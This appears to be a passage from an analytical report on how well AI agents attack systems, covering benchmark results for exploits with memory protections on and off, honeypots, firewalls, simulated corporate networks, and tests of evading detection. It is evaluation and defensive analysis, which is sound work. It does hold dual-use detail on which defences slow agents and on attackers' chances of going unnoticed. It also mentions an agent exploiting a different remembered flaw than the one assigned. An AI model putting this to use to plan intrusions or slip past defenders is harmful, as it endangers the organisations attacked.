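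Suppose that an agent is capable of succeeding on a share *s* of targets and that each attempt on one of those has an independent chance *p* of working. After *n* attempts, the expected share of successes is

s × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

More attempts bring the success rate closer to *s* but never above it. With *p* at 0.3 and *s* at 1, five attempts give 83%. If a firewall limits *s* to one third, five attempts give 28% and a thousand give 33%.

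Three challenges in the Wiz Research and Irregular study fit the first case. Agents solved them in 30% to 60% of runs, so if runs were independent, the chance of at least one success in five would be 83% to 99%. At about $2 per run, five runs cost roughly $10. Wiz and Irregular count these challenges as solved and argue that so few repeats are unlikely to set off an alarm. The study didn't test this, because nobody was monitoring the targets.

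When Liu and colleagues at Fudan University tested GPT-5.5 on web applications without hints, it found 16.1% of the flaws in an average run and 28% across three runs. It found 33% in an average run with hints, so repetition recovered most of what the agent had lost by not knowing where to look. But if every flaw had had the same 16.1% chance of being found in each run, three runs would have found about 41%. The agent kept finding some of the same flaws, so more runs would probably have added fewer and fewer new ones.

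*LLM-Based Penetration Testing in the Presence of Honeypots* (Xie, Nagasubramaniam and colleagues, 2026) varied how much an agent could spend on o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. The agent faced 12 genuine vulnerable machines and 8 honeypots. With $1, it broke into an average of 0.33 genuine machines. With $5, it averaged 2.33 when it chose targets at random, 3.00 when it divided the money evenly and 3.66 when it used a system for recognising honeypots. It could break into at most four of the genuine machines whatever its budget, so the extra money brought it close to its limit.

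The pool contained only machines that already looked vulnerable, but Xie and colleagues estimate that screening out 1,000 others would add $2 to $3 to the cost. They did three runs at each budget, and their testbed made honeypots easy to recognise once the agent was inside, so the exact figures may not hold on a real network. The low cost of screening still suggests that a large number of safe machines is only a minor obstacle when their software versions are visible from outside.

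Extra attempts seem to help much less against a WAF. If each attempt in the 2025 version of *PACEbench* had had an independent 30% chance of getting past the firewall, a model would have had about a 0.5% chance of failing all 15 attempts, yet all seven models did. The attempts weren't really independent, because a model tends to repeat its own mistakes, and for the same reason a sixth attempt by the same model might not have helped.

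Attempts are also riskier for an attacker in the field than in these tests. None of the agents in PACEbench lost access after a blocked request, whereas someone reading a real firewall's log may block the attacker's address. Searching can also alert defenders. In the networks that Liu and colleagues at Fudan built for a separate part of their study, agents repeatedly set off honeypots and left warnings in the logs. A search that costs only a few dollars extra could therefore still reduce *u*, the chance of finishing before somebody responds.

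### What a stronger model can recover

A stronger model can raise both *p* and *s*. Models appear to be getting steadily better at search. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found more flags on mixed hosts than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did with the same agent program, but GPT-5.5 still missed half of the flaws it could exploit with hints. Better agent programs could help too. Wiz and Irregular found that their agents rarely used standard tools for finding hidden pages unless told to, which an attacker could fix without a new model.

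How well decoys work depends partly on whether the agent expects them. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) reports that Rouxii, an agent built for authorised break-in tests, correctly identified open-source honeypots in 97% of cases when its instructions included clues about them, and in 19% without the clues. But those honeypots are public and look alike, while Roh and colleagues designed decoys for each application. Their decoys worked even though the attackers had instructions to be sceptical of convenient shortcuts. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of its 110 valid runs against the decoys, and in five of those reports it also labelled something else as a decoy.

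Claude Opus 4.8 broke into 5 of the 40 defended targets and ARTEX into none. Opus 4.8 may have done better because it is a stronger attacker, but the two also had different instructions and agent programs and faced different decoys, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the model.

The table and text of the February 2026 report disagree about whether models have improved against firewalls. The table shows an improvement from 0 of 3 to 1 of 3 within a few months, in which case current models may do better still. The text gives no sign of improvement, but no model released since has been tested. Roh and colleagues had capable 2026 attackers and 40 suitable targets but didn't compare their decoys with an ordinary WAF. None of these experiments put a login in front of an otherwise unchanged target. A login might completely stop an agent that has no account, or the agent might find a weak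 password, and these would have opposite effects on *r*.

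## Experiments that switch memory protections on and off

Standard memory protections stop most of the exploits that AI agents write, but the strongest agents still get past them on some flaws. *ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on real flaws with the protections off, then repeated the solved tasks with the protections on. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from April 2026, exploited 157 flaws without the protections and 45 of those with them. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 went from 120 to 21. Tests in a container without the protections therefore overstate how often exploits would work on a machine that has them. The overstatement is probably smaller than these figures suggest, because the way the researchers did the repeat runs exaggerates the loss.

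The protections affect only memory errors, in which a program reads or writes memory it shouldn't. An attack on a missing permission check, like the one in the WordPress add-on, works just as well with every memory protection switched on. The results therefore apply more to browsers, file-processing libraries and operating system kernels than to most of the web applications in CVE-Bench.

### What the protections do

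A program's memory holds its data and also information that controls what the program does next. An attacker who can overwrite that information may be able to make the program run code of their choice. ExploitGym can switch four kinds of protection on and off:

- *Stack canaries* are secret values that the compiler places next to the record of where a function should return when it finishes. The program checks the value before returning and stops if something has overwritten it.
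- *Address space layout randomisation* (ASLR) loads a program's code, libraries and data at unpredictable addresses each time it starts, so an attacker can't know in advance where anything is. The program's own code moves only if the developer compiled it as a position-independent executable (PIE). KASLR does the same for the kernel when the machine boots.
- *The V8 heap sandbox* protects V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome and related browsers. Objects that a web page creates refer to outside memory by a number in a table instead of an address, so a corrupted object can't point straight to any place in memory.
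- *Limits on user namespaces* restrict a Linux feature that lets an ordinary process act as an administrator inside a closed-off part of the system. Such a process can use kernel functions that ordinary users normally can't, including any flaws in them.

In the model from earlier, canaries, randomisation and the heap sandbox reduce *e*, the chance that an exploit works once it reaches the vulnerable code. Limits on user namespaces mostly reduce *r*, because they keep the attacker from reaching that code.

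### Why one image can be two different tests

Some of these protections are part of the compiled program, so a container image carries them to any machine. Others belong to the kernel, which the image doesn't contain.

| Setting | Who controls it | When it takes effect | Does the image carry it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack canaries | Whoever compiles the program | Build | Yes |
| Position-independent code | Whoever compiles the program | Build | Yes |
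| V8 heap sandbox | Whoever builds V8 | Build | Yes |
| Allowed system calls, memory and processor limits | The operator | Container start | No |
| ASLR | The host's kernel | Each program start | No |
| KASLR | The host's kernel | Boot | No |
| Limits on user namespaces | The host's kernel settings | While the host is running | No |

Suppose two laboratories test the same agent on the same container image of a program with a memory error. One laboratory's host has ASLR switched on, and the other's has it switched off for debugging. An exploit that relies on fixed addresses works only in the second laboratory. In ExploitGym's ordinary programs, Mythos Preview's successes fell from 107 to 25 when the researchers turned on ASLR, PIE and canaries together. ASLR alone might have a smaller effect, but the two laboratories could still publish very different scores without either making an error.

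Host settings can also differ between a test and a deployment. If a company ran the benchmark's exact image on a host with stricter memory protections than the test host, the benchmark score would overstate the agent's chances there, while looser protections would make the score an understatement. A score for memory errors is therefore hard to apply elsewhere unless the report also gives the test host's kernel version and settings.

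An ordinary container isn't a suitable target for testing kernel flaws, because it shares its kernel with the machine that runs the test. A crash would end every other run on that machine, and a successful attack could give the agent control of the grader. The host also runs only one kernel at a time, while testing a flaw requires a kernel version that contains it. A virtual machine solves both problems by booting its own kernel. ExploitGym starts a new virtual machine for each connection to a kernel target and confines the agent's process inside it. The agent has to gain control of that kernel to read the hidden text, because administrator rights within a user namespace aren't enough.

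Companies that run many containers on one machine have the same weakness. An intruder who breaks into one container and has a working kernel exploit may be able to reach the others.

### How ExploitGym works

ExploitGym has 898 tasks, each based on a real flaw that the software's developers have since fixed. Of these, 520 target ordinary programs from 161 open-source projects, such as the video software FFmpeg and the encryption library OpenSSL. Another 185 target V8, and 193 target the Linux kernel.

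The agent receives the source code, the compiled program, a description of the flaw and an input that triggers it. It must turn that input into an exploit that runs code on a separate copy of the program and retrieves a hidden flag. A second AI agent then reads the attempt and decides whether the exploit used the intended flaw. Many of the ordinary programs come from CyberGym, and Wang and colleagues rebuilt them without CyberGym's error detectors, which block exploits.

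In the main run, each model had one attempt of up to two hours per task, with the protections off. The model companies also switched off their own misuse filters. When the researchers turned OpenAI's default filters back on for GPT-5.5, the model made no progress on any exploit. The scores therefore apply to an attacker with unrestricted access to the model.

Some parts of the setup are easier than a real attack. The agent has the exact compiled program, while an attacker may have to guess which build a company uses, though this matters less for Chrome, which anyone can download. The ordinary programs are mostly built around fuzzing entry points, small programs that pass test inputs straight to the code under test. A product that includes the same library may never pass an outsider's data to the faulty function. The agent can also reset the target as often as it likes, and nobody notices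 when the target crashes.

An exploit that works once in 16 tries has about a 72% chance of retrieving the flag within 20 tries, and ExploitGym counts it the same as one that works every time. The same exploit would have about a 6% chance against a service whose staff investigate the first crash. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) note in the Anthropic report *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that real attackers may get only one attempt, which makes stability important.

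Other parts of the setup make the test harder. The agent doesn't receive the developers' fix, although attackers can often read the fix for a flaw in open-source software. It can't search the web, and it has no specialised tools for writing exploits unless it installs or builds them. Some of the 898 flaws may also be impossible to exploit, since many came from automated testing that looks for crashes rather than ways to take over a program.

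### Results with the protections off and on

The table shows how the two best models did in each group.

| Targets | Mythos Preview, off | Mythos Preview, on | GPT-5.5, off | GPT-5.5, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary programs (520) | 107 | 25 | 71 | 10 |
| V8 (185) | 38 | 17 | 27 | 3 |
| Linux kernel (193) | 12 | 3 | 22 | 8 |
| All (898) | 157 | 45 | 120 | 21 |

Mythos Preview exploited 17.5% of the flaws without the protections. With them, it succeeded on 45, or 5.0% of the full set. GPT-5.5 exploited 13.4% without the protections and 2.3% with them. *e* fell roughly 3.5-fold for Mythos Preview and nearly sixfold for GPT-5.5. In the survey figures, web application firewalls appeared to reduce *r* by a factor of less than two on average. For memory errors, leaving out standard protections may therefore distort a test more than leaving out a firewall does.

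The loss was much larger for weaker models. GPT-5.4 went from 54 successes to 3, and Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 went from a combined 38 to none. A test without protections can therefore show steady progress across a series of models when none of them can exploit a protected program, and it can fail to show when a model first becomes able to. The trend also suggests that protections will make less difference as models improve, although only three models had any successes with protections on.

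In one run with the protections off, GPT-5.4 started with a five-line V8 test case that crashed only a debugging build and caused an ordinary error message in the normal build. In 71 minutes and for $15.80, it produced an exploit that ran code on the target. The model no longer succeeded when the protections were turned back on.

Only Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GLM-5.1 exploited a clearly smaller share of the flaws in V8 than in ordinary programs, although Wang and colleagues describe V8 as substantially harder. Without protections, the two leading models were Mythos Preview, which exploited 20.6% of the flaws in ordinary programs and 20.5% of those in V8, and GPT-5.5, which exploited 13.7% and 14.6%. The kernel was harder for both models, and it is the only group in which GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview. With the protections on, GPT-5.5 still succeeded in 8 of the 22 kernel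 cases it had solved without them. Those numbers are too small to show that either model is generally better at getting past kernel protections.

These are percentages of flaws, while the *e* in the earlier model is the chance of success against one deployed copy. The difference matters because an attacker can write an exploit once and use it on many machines. GPT-5.5 cost an average of $34.55 per task, including failures, or about $259 per successful exploit. If a full run with protections had cost the same and produced 21 exploits, each would have cost about $1,480, which is still cheap for an exploit that works on thousands of computers. Kernel exploits are less reusable because a different version or configuration may require a different exploit.

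### Problems with the rerun

Wang and colleagues reran only the tasks that each model had already solved. This could have missed some successes, because each model had one attempt per task and luck affects whether a single attempt succeeds. Although protections rarely make a flaw easier to exploit, a model that failed a task in the main run could have solved it on another try, even with the protections on.

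Suppose a model has a 60% chance of solving each of 100 tasks without protections and a 20% chance with them, and that the attempts are independent. It would solve about 60 in the main run. Rerunning only those 60 with protections would give about 12 successes, while rerunning all 100 would give about 20. Rerunning only the solved tasks therefore makes the protections look more effective than they are, and Mythos Preview's 45 is probably lower than its score would have been on all 898 tasks with the protections on.

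Chance seems to have had a noticeable effect. In a separate run with a six-hour limit, the chart appears to show 127 successes for Mythos Preview after two hours, compared with 157 in the main run. The longer limit may have changed its pacing, but the gap suggests that the model would have failed some of the tasks it had solved if it had tried them again, even without protections. Wang and colleagues report no such repeat. If a repeat had produced 120 successes, for example, the 45 successes with protections on would be 38% of the baseline instead of 29%.

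The rerun also switched on each group's protections together. ExploitGym can control them one at a time, but the published results give only "off" and "on", so it's unclear whether ASLR accounted for most of the effect or whether a particular combination was needed. This limits how well the results apply to a deployment that has only some of the protections. Wang and colleagues call the protections standard and widely used but don't measure how many machines have them. For devices whose makers left them all out, the unprotected score would be the better guide.

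### More time and more models

Mythos Preview's total rose from 127 after two hours to 204 after six, with no clear levelling off, while Claude Opus 4.6's rose from 15 to 16. The two-hour score therefore understates what a strong model can do for an attacker with no deadline, but it is close to the limit for a weaker model.

Extra time is less risky for the attacker here than in the searches described earlier, which can set off alarms. An agent can develop an exploit on its own copy of the software and connect to the company's systems only when the exploit is ready, so four more hours of work have little effect on *u*, the chance of finishing before somebody responds. This doesn't apply to software that the attacker can't obtain.

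An attacker with access to several models could also solve more tasks than one using any single model. In the two-hour runs, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks, Mythos Preview solved another 66, and GPT-5.5 another 29. All seven models together solved 190, and adding the six-hour runs brings the total to 239, or 27% of the benchmark. Wang and colleagues don't report a six-hour run with protections on, or how much the models' remaining successes overlap, so the gain under those conditions is unknown.

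### Flags captured through other flaws

ExploitGym's main score counts only break-ins that used the intended flaw. Mythos Preview captured 226 flags, 69 of them through other flaws. GPT-5.5 captured 210, including 90 through other flaws. Counting all flags narrows the gap between the two models from 37 tasks to 16.

In most cases that Wang and colleagues examined, the agent had found a more useful flaw near the one it was studying. More rarely, it decided that the intended flaw couldn't be exploited and searched the rest of the program for another. The researchers exclude these successes from the main score so that models can be compared on the same flaw and the score reflects how dangerous that flaw is. Both are good reasons, but an attacker can use any flaw that works, so the main score underestimates how often an agent can break into a program of that age.

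The flags also partly measure *a*, the chance that some other route works. Mythos Preview succeeded through another flaw on 69 of the 741 tasks (9.3%) that it didn't solve as intended, and GPT-5.5 did so on 90 of 778 (11.6%). These figures cover only other flaws in the same target. A company's weak passwords and other programs would raise *a* further.

But the flags captured in this way may not show much about up-to-date software. The targets are old versions, and a model may have learned of other public flaws in them during training. A deployed copy of the same age would have those flaws too, but installing the latest release would remove the known ones. Wang and colleagues also reran only the intended successes with the protections on. If the protections stopped the same share of the other successes, about 20 of Mythos Preview's 69 would remain. More could remain, since the agents often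 switched to the other flaws because they were easier to exploit.

The split between intended and unintended flaws is also slightly uncertain. Two experts checked the AI judges on 58 successful attempts. The verdicts of a judge based on GPT-5.5 matched theirs every time, while a judge based on Claude Opus 4.6 wrongly counted two unrelated flaws as intended. Only the Claude judge assessed Mythos Preview's results, so a few of the 157 counted as intended may belong with the 69 counted as unintended, though the total of 226 would stay the same.

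### GPT-6 Astra and other later scores

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 42.4% on ExploitGym, according to the company's announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*. OpenAI doesn't say whether the memory protections were on, either there or in the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the test in more detail. They were probably off, because Cheng and colleagues describe that as the benchmark's baseline setting.

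OpenAI's test conditions also differed from the original study's in other ways. OpenAI used a newer version with 869 tasks, which keeps the agent offline throughout, and limited how much text the model could produce instead of how long it could run. Only exploits of the intended flaw counted. The score corresponds to about 368 tasks.

| Model | Score | Published by | Time limit | Memory protections |
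|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 17.5% | Wang and colleagues | Two hours | Off |
| GPT-5.5 | 13.4% | Wang and colleagues | Two hours | Off |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 30.3% | OpenAI | None | Not stated |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 30.4% | OpenAI | Not stated | Not stated |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | OpenAI | None | Not stated |

Part of the rise in the table may come from differences in test conditions. Machine Heart's *How GPT‑5.5‑Cyber Beats Mythos 5 in CyberGym Benchmarks*, a news article about an earlier OpenAI release, reports OpenAI's own score for GPT-5.5 as 25.95%, nearly twice the 13.4% in the original study. It gives 39.5% for GPT-5.5-Cyber, a version for authorised security work. GPT-6 Astra's lead over GPT-5.5-Cyber is much smaller than its lead over GPT-5.6 Sol, though the two tests may have used different settings.

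If the 42.4% was measured with the protections off, and turning them on removed the same share of successes as it did for Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Astra would still exploit about 12% of the flaws. The figure might be higher, since stronger models lost a smaller share in the original study. If the protections were already on, the 42.4% would be a far more serious result, more than eight times the 5.0% that Mythos Preview achieved with them on. OpenAI could settle the question by stating in its system card whether the protections were on.

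Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 also doesn't state which memory protection setting the company used for its ExploitGym tests. It explains that testers can switch the protections on or off, and gives results for two and six hours. The model under test also served as the judge.

### A benchmark with the protections always on

ExploitBench, a benchmark from researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, avoids this uncertainty. It covers 41 known flaws in V8. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, describes the benchmark's targets as default release builds with the heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries enabled. The grader replays each exploit with memory arranged in several different ways, so guessing one address correctly isn't enough to pass.

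Cheng and colleagues report that in ExploitBench, Mythos Preview exploited 21 of the 41 flaws (51%) to run code of its choice with these protections on. In ExploitGym, it did so for only 17 of 185 V8 flaws (9%). It had six attempts per flaw in ExploitBench but effectively two at most in ExploitGym, where it had to succeed without protections before trying with them. In ExploitBench, the agent also receives the developers' fix, and the flaws come from a list of V8 exploits, whereas many of ExploitGym's come from automated crash reports. Attackers can choose flaws that look promising and try repeatedly, so ExploitGym's score with protections on probably understates their chance of finding at least one flaw they can exploit.

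Later models have done better. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 produced full exploits in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs (54%). In another Anthropic test, which used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and some other defences, the same model succeeded in 245 of 250 runs (98%). The two tests use different engines and flaws, so the gap between them doesn't measure the protections' effect, but the less protected test has almost no room left to show improvement.

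GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench by running code on the target for all 41 flaws within five attempts each. OpenAI warns that the model may remember some of these flaws from training. In one task, it couldn't exploit the assigned flaw, so it used a different V8 flaw it remembered. This counted as a success on ExploitBench, but ExploitGym's judge would probably have rejected it.

OpenAI then tested the model on 20 serious V8 flaws that became public between June and August 2026, after its training data ended. The model scored 39.0%, against 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI attributes some of Sol's low score to a limit on the number of steps, and reports that Sol scored 11.5% at similar settings when it hit fewer limits. Some of the 20 flaws may be impossible to exploit in this test, so memory may not explain the whole fall from 100%. The higher score is still relevant to attacks that use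 old, public flaws against unpatched copies, but the lower score is a better guide to what the model can do in the first weeks after a flaw becomes public.

Protections can also delay an agent without stopping it. In OpenAI's test on a complete browser, GPT-6 Astra needed 29 hours to break into a build that lacked some production protections, and another 12 hours to adapt its exploit to the official release. Both attempts would have counted as failures under a two-hour limit.

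## Simulated networks and real products without planted flaws

The strongest AI agents of late 2026 can take over a simulated company network that has standard defences and no planted way in, and they can find and exploit new flaws in current products. Test containers lack neighbouring machines and internal defences, which is now a weaker reason to think that container scores overstate these agents' ability. But no security team was defending the simulated network, and laboratories have little evidence on how often defenders would detect the agents.

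### The Last Ones

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for attack and defence exercises. It previously adapted public exercises like those in Cybench, but these were too simple for advanced models and represented defensive monitoring poorly (Ghanem, 2025, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*).

The Last Ones is a range that imitates a small, weakly defended company. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), the agent's goal is to steal data from a protected internal database. The route has 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones, and the agent has to exploit flaws, steal login details and move from machine to machine. AISI planted this route, so a solution is certain to exist, as in CVE-Bench, but the agent has to complete a long chain to reach it. If each step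 worked 98% of the time and the agent could not retry any of them, it would finish about 52% of its runs.

*Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on The Last Ones and on a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Agents got further with more computing power, and each tenfold increase added a similar amount of progress, with no sign of levelling off.

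In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete The Last Ones, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). The first version AISI tested finished 3 of 10 attempts, according to the news report *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI later tested a newer version, which finished 6 of 10, and GPT-5.5, which finished 3 of 10. With so few attempts, those differences could be chance. But the newer Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete the industrial range, Cooling Tower, which it finished in 3 of 10 attempts.

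AISI could not say whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* quotes AISI's warning that its ranges had no active defenders or defensive tools, and that agents were not penalized for setting off alerts. AISI planned to build ranges with endpoint detection and live incident response. Zero Energy, its hardest range so far, has endpoint protection but still no incident response.

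### Zero Energy

Zero Energy simulates the network of a fictional company that does commercially sensitive research. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that AISI spent five months designing, building and securing the network with SpecterOps, a security company. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre helped review the design. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the network as threat-modelled, meaning that the designers worked out likely attacks in advance and planned defences against them. They did not deliberately leave any way in.

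*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives the fullest description of the network. The network has three separate "forests" of Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing accounts and permissions on a company's Windows machines. One is for the corporate side, one for managing the network and one for research. Each has its own administrators, so an intruder who takes over one doesn't automatically control the others.

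The network also has single sign-on, endpoint protection and signed or encrypted internal traffic. Administrators do their most sensitive work from a dedicated workstation, so an intruder on an ordinary office computer is less likely to find their login details.

Each agent started on its own machine, with a connection to the network but no account on it. Its goal was to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research forest, which it had to prove by recovering the hash (the scrambled form) of the main administrator's password. It received no guidance beyond this objective and had no internet access.

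| Model | Runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated infrastructure fault ended GPT-6 Astra's twelfth run early, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Thesis9 points out that some news coverage compared breaking into a network with building one when it contrasted those five hours with the five months AISI had spent on the range.

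Twelve successes in twelve independent runs would be good evidence that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy is at least 78%. They would be much weaker evidence about its success rate on other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. A network with a different layout could be much harder or easier, and a hundred more runs on Zero Energy wouldn't show which.

GPT-5.6 Sol's failures are also hard to interpret. Every target in CVE-Bench has an attack that is confirmed to work. Nobody had confirmed one for Zero Energy, so Sol's results alone could have meant that the network was secure. The Astra models showed that it wasn't. AISI notes that Sol might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different instructions, so we can't tell how close Sol came.

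The Astra models formed hypotheses about the defended services, designed experiments to test them, combined what they learned on different systems, and built or repaired their own tools. AISI found this striking and had not seen it in its earlier ranges. By contrast, when the agents that Wiz and Irregular tested in January 2026 had a whole domain to search, they jumped between websites and ran superficial tests.

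AISI considers Zero Energy significantly harder than The Last Ones but can't put a number on the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra, a newer model, didn't need a larger budget to solve the harder range. It used a median of 73.1 million tokens (units of text that a model processes) per run, less than the 100 million AISI had allowed for some runs on The Last Ones. AISI had expected Zero Energy to stay unsolved for much longer. Two models now solve it every time, so the range can distinguish them only by speed and cost.

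### How the test conditions affect the result

AISI lists many ways Zero Energy differs from a real company's network. Most made the agent's task easier, but several made it harder.

| Condition in the test | Likely effect on the agent's success, compared with a real company |
|---|---|
| No SOC or incident response | Raises it |
| Unintended access to internal systems | Raises it |
| Credential Guard switched off | Raises it by an unknown amount |
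| Patches from before September 2026 | Raises it compared with companies that patch quickly |
| Model's cyber safeguards switched off | Raises it compared with the public version of the model |
| Narrow goal | Raises it compared with a complete theft or ransomware attack |
| No cloud services | Could raise or lower it |
| No real users or old systems | Probably lowers it |
| No internet access or human help | Lowers it |

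Without a SOC, the chance that the agent would finish before anyone stopped it (*u*) was close to 1. Automated endpoint protection could have blocked some of the agent's actions, but no person or AI followed up. In CISA's exercise, the water organisation's team isolated three computers within 20 minutes. A team like that would have had many hours to act during a typical run. But the intrusions that Mandiant investigated went undiscovered for a median of 14 days, long enough for GPT-6.2 Astra to complete more than 20 median runs. A real SOC could therefore make a large difference or none, depending on whether it notices the agent.

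An error in the range's router caused the unintended access. AISI had meant the agent to break into machines on the edge of the network before reaching the internal ones, but the error let it skip that step and reach protected internal services, including the servers that manage accounts. AISI describes this as a position of assumed compromise, as though an attacker already had a foothold.

This is more realistic than it may seem, because the router error gave the agent something like the foothold that an attacker might otherwise get from a deceptive email. CISA's red team got into both organisations by deceiving staff, and Zero Energy had no staff to deceive. But a compromised office computer would also give an attacker an employee's login, which the agents didn't have. In the next version, AISI plans to start some runs outside the network and others from an existing foothold.

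Until then, the 100% success rate mostly describes the takeover that follows entry. A real attacker also needs a way in and enough time to finish. SaferAI estimated that human ransomware groups have a 60% chance of getting into a smaller company. Suppose an agent has the same chance of getting in, always completes the takeover if nobody interrupts it, and has a 50% chance of finishing before somebody responds. It would then succeed 30% of the time. A stronger model could do better by getting in more often or attracting less attention, but a higher score on this range would not measure either ability.

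Credential Guard is a Windows feature that isolates some login secrets from the rest of the operating system. AISI had to switch it off, along with the technology it depends on, because it didn't work well on virtual machines running inside other virtual machines. The feature is relevant to a test whose goal is to recover a password hash, but it doesn't protect every place where Windows keeps such secrets. Repeating the test on physical machines with the feature on and off would show how much it affects the results. *ExploitGym* makes a similar comparison for memory protections.

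The systems' outdated patches probably matter less. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra from 10 to 13 November, so the systems were at least two months behind, but the data from Verizon and Qualys show that many real companies patch no faster.

The lack of cloud services could have made the simulated network either easier or harder to attack than a real one. Most companies use outside services to manage logins, and AISI considers a network that runs entirely on a company's own machines unusual today. Cloud services would have given the agent more to learn and more barriers to get past, but also more routes of attack. CISA's team reached the cloud systems of both organisations it tested.

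Zero Energy is also unusually tidy. Real company networks accumulate forgotten accounts, unsupported machines and old workarounds. These would raise *a*, the chance that some other route works, and at a neglected company they could outweigh all the advantages that AISI gave the agents.

AISI describes the results as "a floor, not a ceiling". This is reasonable for the models' performance in the range, which better tools, a larger budget or an expert's help could improve. But the results aren't necessarily a floor for attacks on real companies, because an alert SOC could push the success rate well below the one in the test.

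### Current products with no planted flaw

Irregular's benchmark FrontierCyber tests agents on current, off-the-shelf software and hardware. Each challenge sets a security objective that the testers can verify, but has no planted flaw or predefined route. The agent may have to discover a new flaw or exploit a known one in a realistic configuration. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which describes tests done with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges (38%) and GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34 (15%).

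| Predicted difficulty | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 14% | 63% |
| Medium | 15% | 30% |
| Hard | 17% | 39% |
| Elite | 0% | 0% |

Both models did better on the Hard challenges than on the Medium ones, so Irregular's predictions of difficulty are only a rough guide. The zeros in the Elite group may also be based on a small number of challenges. If the percentages are shares of challenges solved, Sol solved no more than about 17% of any group, so its 34 successes imply at least about 195 challenges below Elite and at most about 30 in Elite. A model that could solve 5% of such challenges would have about a one in five chance of failing all 30.

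A solved challenge isn't necessarily a complete break-in. Irregular gives three examples of new flaws that GPT-6 Astra found and exploited:

- In a widely used open-source database, including the latest release, the model ran its own code with the privileges of the database server. An attacker would need network access to the server.
- In the JavaScript engine of a common browser, it ran code inside the affected process. The testers had disabled the browser's content sandbox, which confines such code, so an attacker would need a second flaw to take over an ordinary installation.
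- On an up-to-date phone, an app with permission to read text messages could also change or delete them.

The database exploit would be very serious for an exposed server, but the phone exploit works only if the victim has a particular kind of app, and it doesn't give the attacker control of the phone. The 38% is therefore not the share of current products that GPT-6 Astra could take over.

FrontierCyber nevertheless avoids one objection to container benchmarks. Every flaw in CVE-Bench was public before the benchmark existed, so an owner who had installed the fix would be safe from it. When an agent discovers a new flaw, even diligent owners run vulnerable software until the developer releases a fix, although their filters, logins and settings may still protect them. CVE-Bench can therefore understate how many organisations are exposed to an agent that can find new flaws.

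Irregular also tested longer operations on CyScenarioBench, which has ten scenarios that require planning and recovery from mistakes. GPT-6 Astra's average success rate was 59%, compared with 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and it solved nine of the ten at least once. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench* reports that models often do well on separate tasks but fail when they have to combine them. It argues that tests of single tasks hide these failures and therefore underestimate the risk. But such tests seem more likely to overestimate the risk, since hiding failures makes a model look more capable than it is.

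### Whether agents set off alarms

GPT-6 Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at finding and exploiting flaws, but seems no better at avoiding detection. Irregular tested both models on its Atomic Challenges, 22 narrowly defined tasks in three areas. GPT-6 Astra averaged 100% in simulated network attacks, up from Sol's 94%, and 100% in finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, up from 85%. It averaged 52% in evasion, compared with Sol's 51%.

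GPT-6 Astra solved 20 of the 22 tasks at least once. Since it never failed in the other two areas, both unsolved tasks must have been about evasion. The 52% average may therefore combine tasks that the model nearly always solves with others that it can't solve at all. The 52% doesn't measure the chance of getting past a company's SOC, which would depend on the company's tools and staff and on how many risky actions the attack required. But the flat score suggests that *e*, the chance that an exploit works, can rise quickly from one model to the next without a similar rise in *u*.

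One study, *Synthetic APTs* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, 2026), tested an AI attacker against an active defender. In each of its 20 sessions, an attacker based on Claude Opus 4.6 imitated one of five known hacking groups. The defender was another AI agent, running on either the same model or one made by Alias Robotics, the company where most of the researchers work. It had 30 minutes to change passwords and tighten settings before the attack began. It then watched the alerts, and could block addresses, lock accounts and isolate services. Each session lasted about six hours, including the 30 minutes of preparation.

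The attackers won all ten sessions on a simulated enterprise network, where they took over 2 to 12 machines. In eight of those sessions, they gained control of the defender's management software and used it to run their attack. On a simulated military network, all ten sessions ended in a successful defence or a stalemate. The choice of defending model didn't change the outcome on either network.

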